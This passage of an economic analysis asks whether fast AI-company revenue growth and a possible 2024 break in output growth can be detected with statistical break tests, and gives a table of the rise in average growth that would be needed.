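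Todd attributes much of it to a composition effect, since OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. If these were the only two companies and they grew 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, total growth of 4.7-fold in 2025 would mean that Anthropic's share of revenue rose from 18% to 39% during the year. Total revenue would then grow about 6-fold in 2026 with no change in either company's growth rate.

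The composition effect therefore explains the rise from 4.7 to about 6, but not the further rise to 8. Varying OpenAI's growth between 3- and 4-fold only moves the 2026 figure between 5.5 and 6.6. Either at least one company sped up, or a few strong months made the annualised rate too high. A full year of figures for each company would show which happened.

### Output and productivity

The dispute is about total output, the series in which a recent break is hardest to detect. Suppose yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, and the baseline is the 30 years before 2024. The table shows the smallest rise in average growth that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

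| Years since the break | Rise needed if the date was fixed in advance | Rise needed if the date came from a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | too recent to test |
| 3 | 1.9 points | too recent to test |
| 6 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

Epoch's date of 2024 comes from benchmarks rather than output, so a researcher can use the middle column. To pass the test by the end of 2026, growth would have to average nearly 5% a year for three years, 1.9 points above its old rate of 3%. The modest contribution that Kishtainy described in 2025 would be far too small to detect. With a 30-year baseline, even a permanent rise of half a point would never pass, because the old average is too uncertain.

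The same arithmetic applies to productivity figures, and a rise in productivity is also hard to attribute to AI because output per hour rises when firms lay off their least productive workers or when demand recovers faster than hiring. A jump in productivity would support an AI explanation much better if it were largest in the industries that had adopted AI most and began after they adopted it.

Revenue growth as fast as Todd's could change this quickly. If AI sales started a year at 0.27% of output and grew eightfold, the increase would equal about 1.9% of output. Not all of that would be economic growth, since customers may pay for AI by spending less on other software or on staff. Still, an effect too small for any test to detect would become obvious within one or two such years.

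Until then, a test that searches for the date of a break will be of little use. It excludes the latest 15% of years as possible break dates, so with a 30-year baseline it could not place a break in 2024 until the figures for 2029 are complete.
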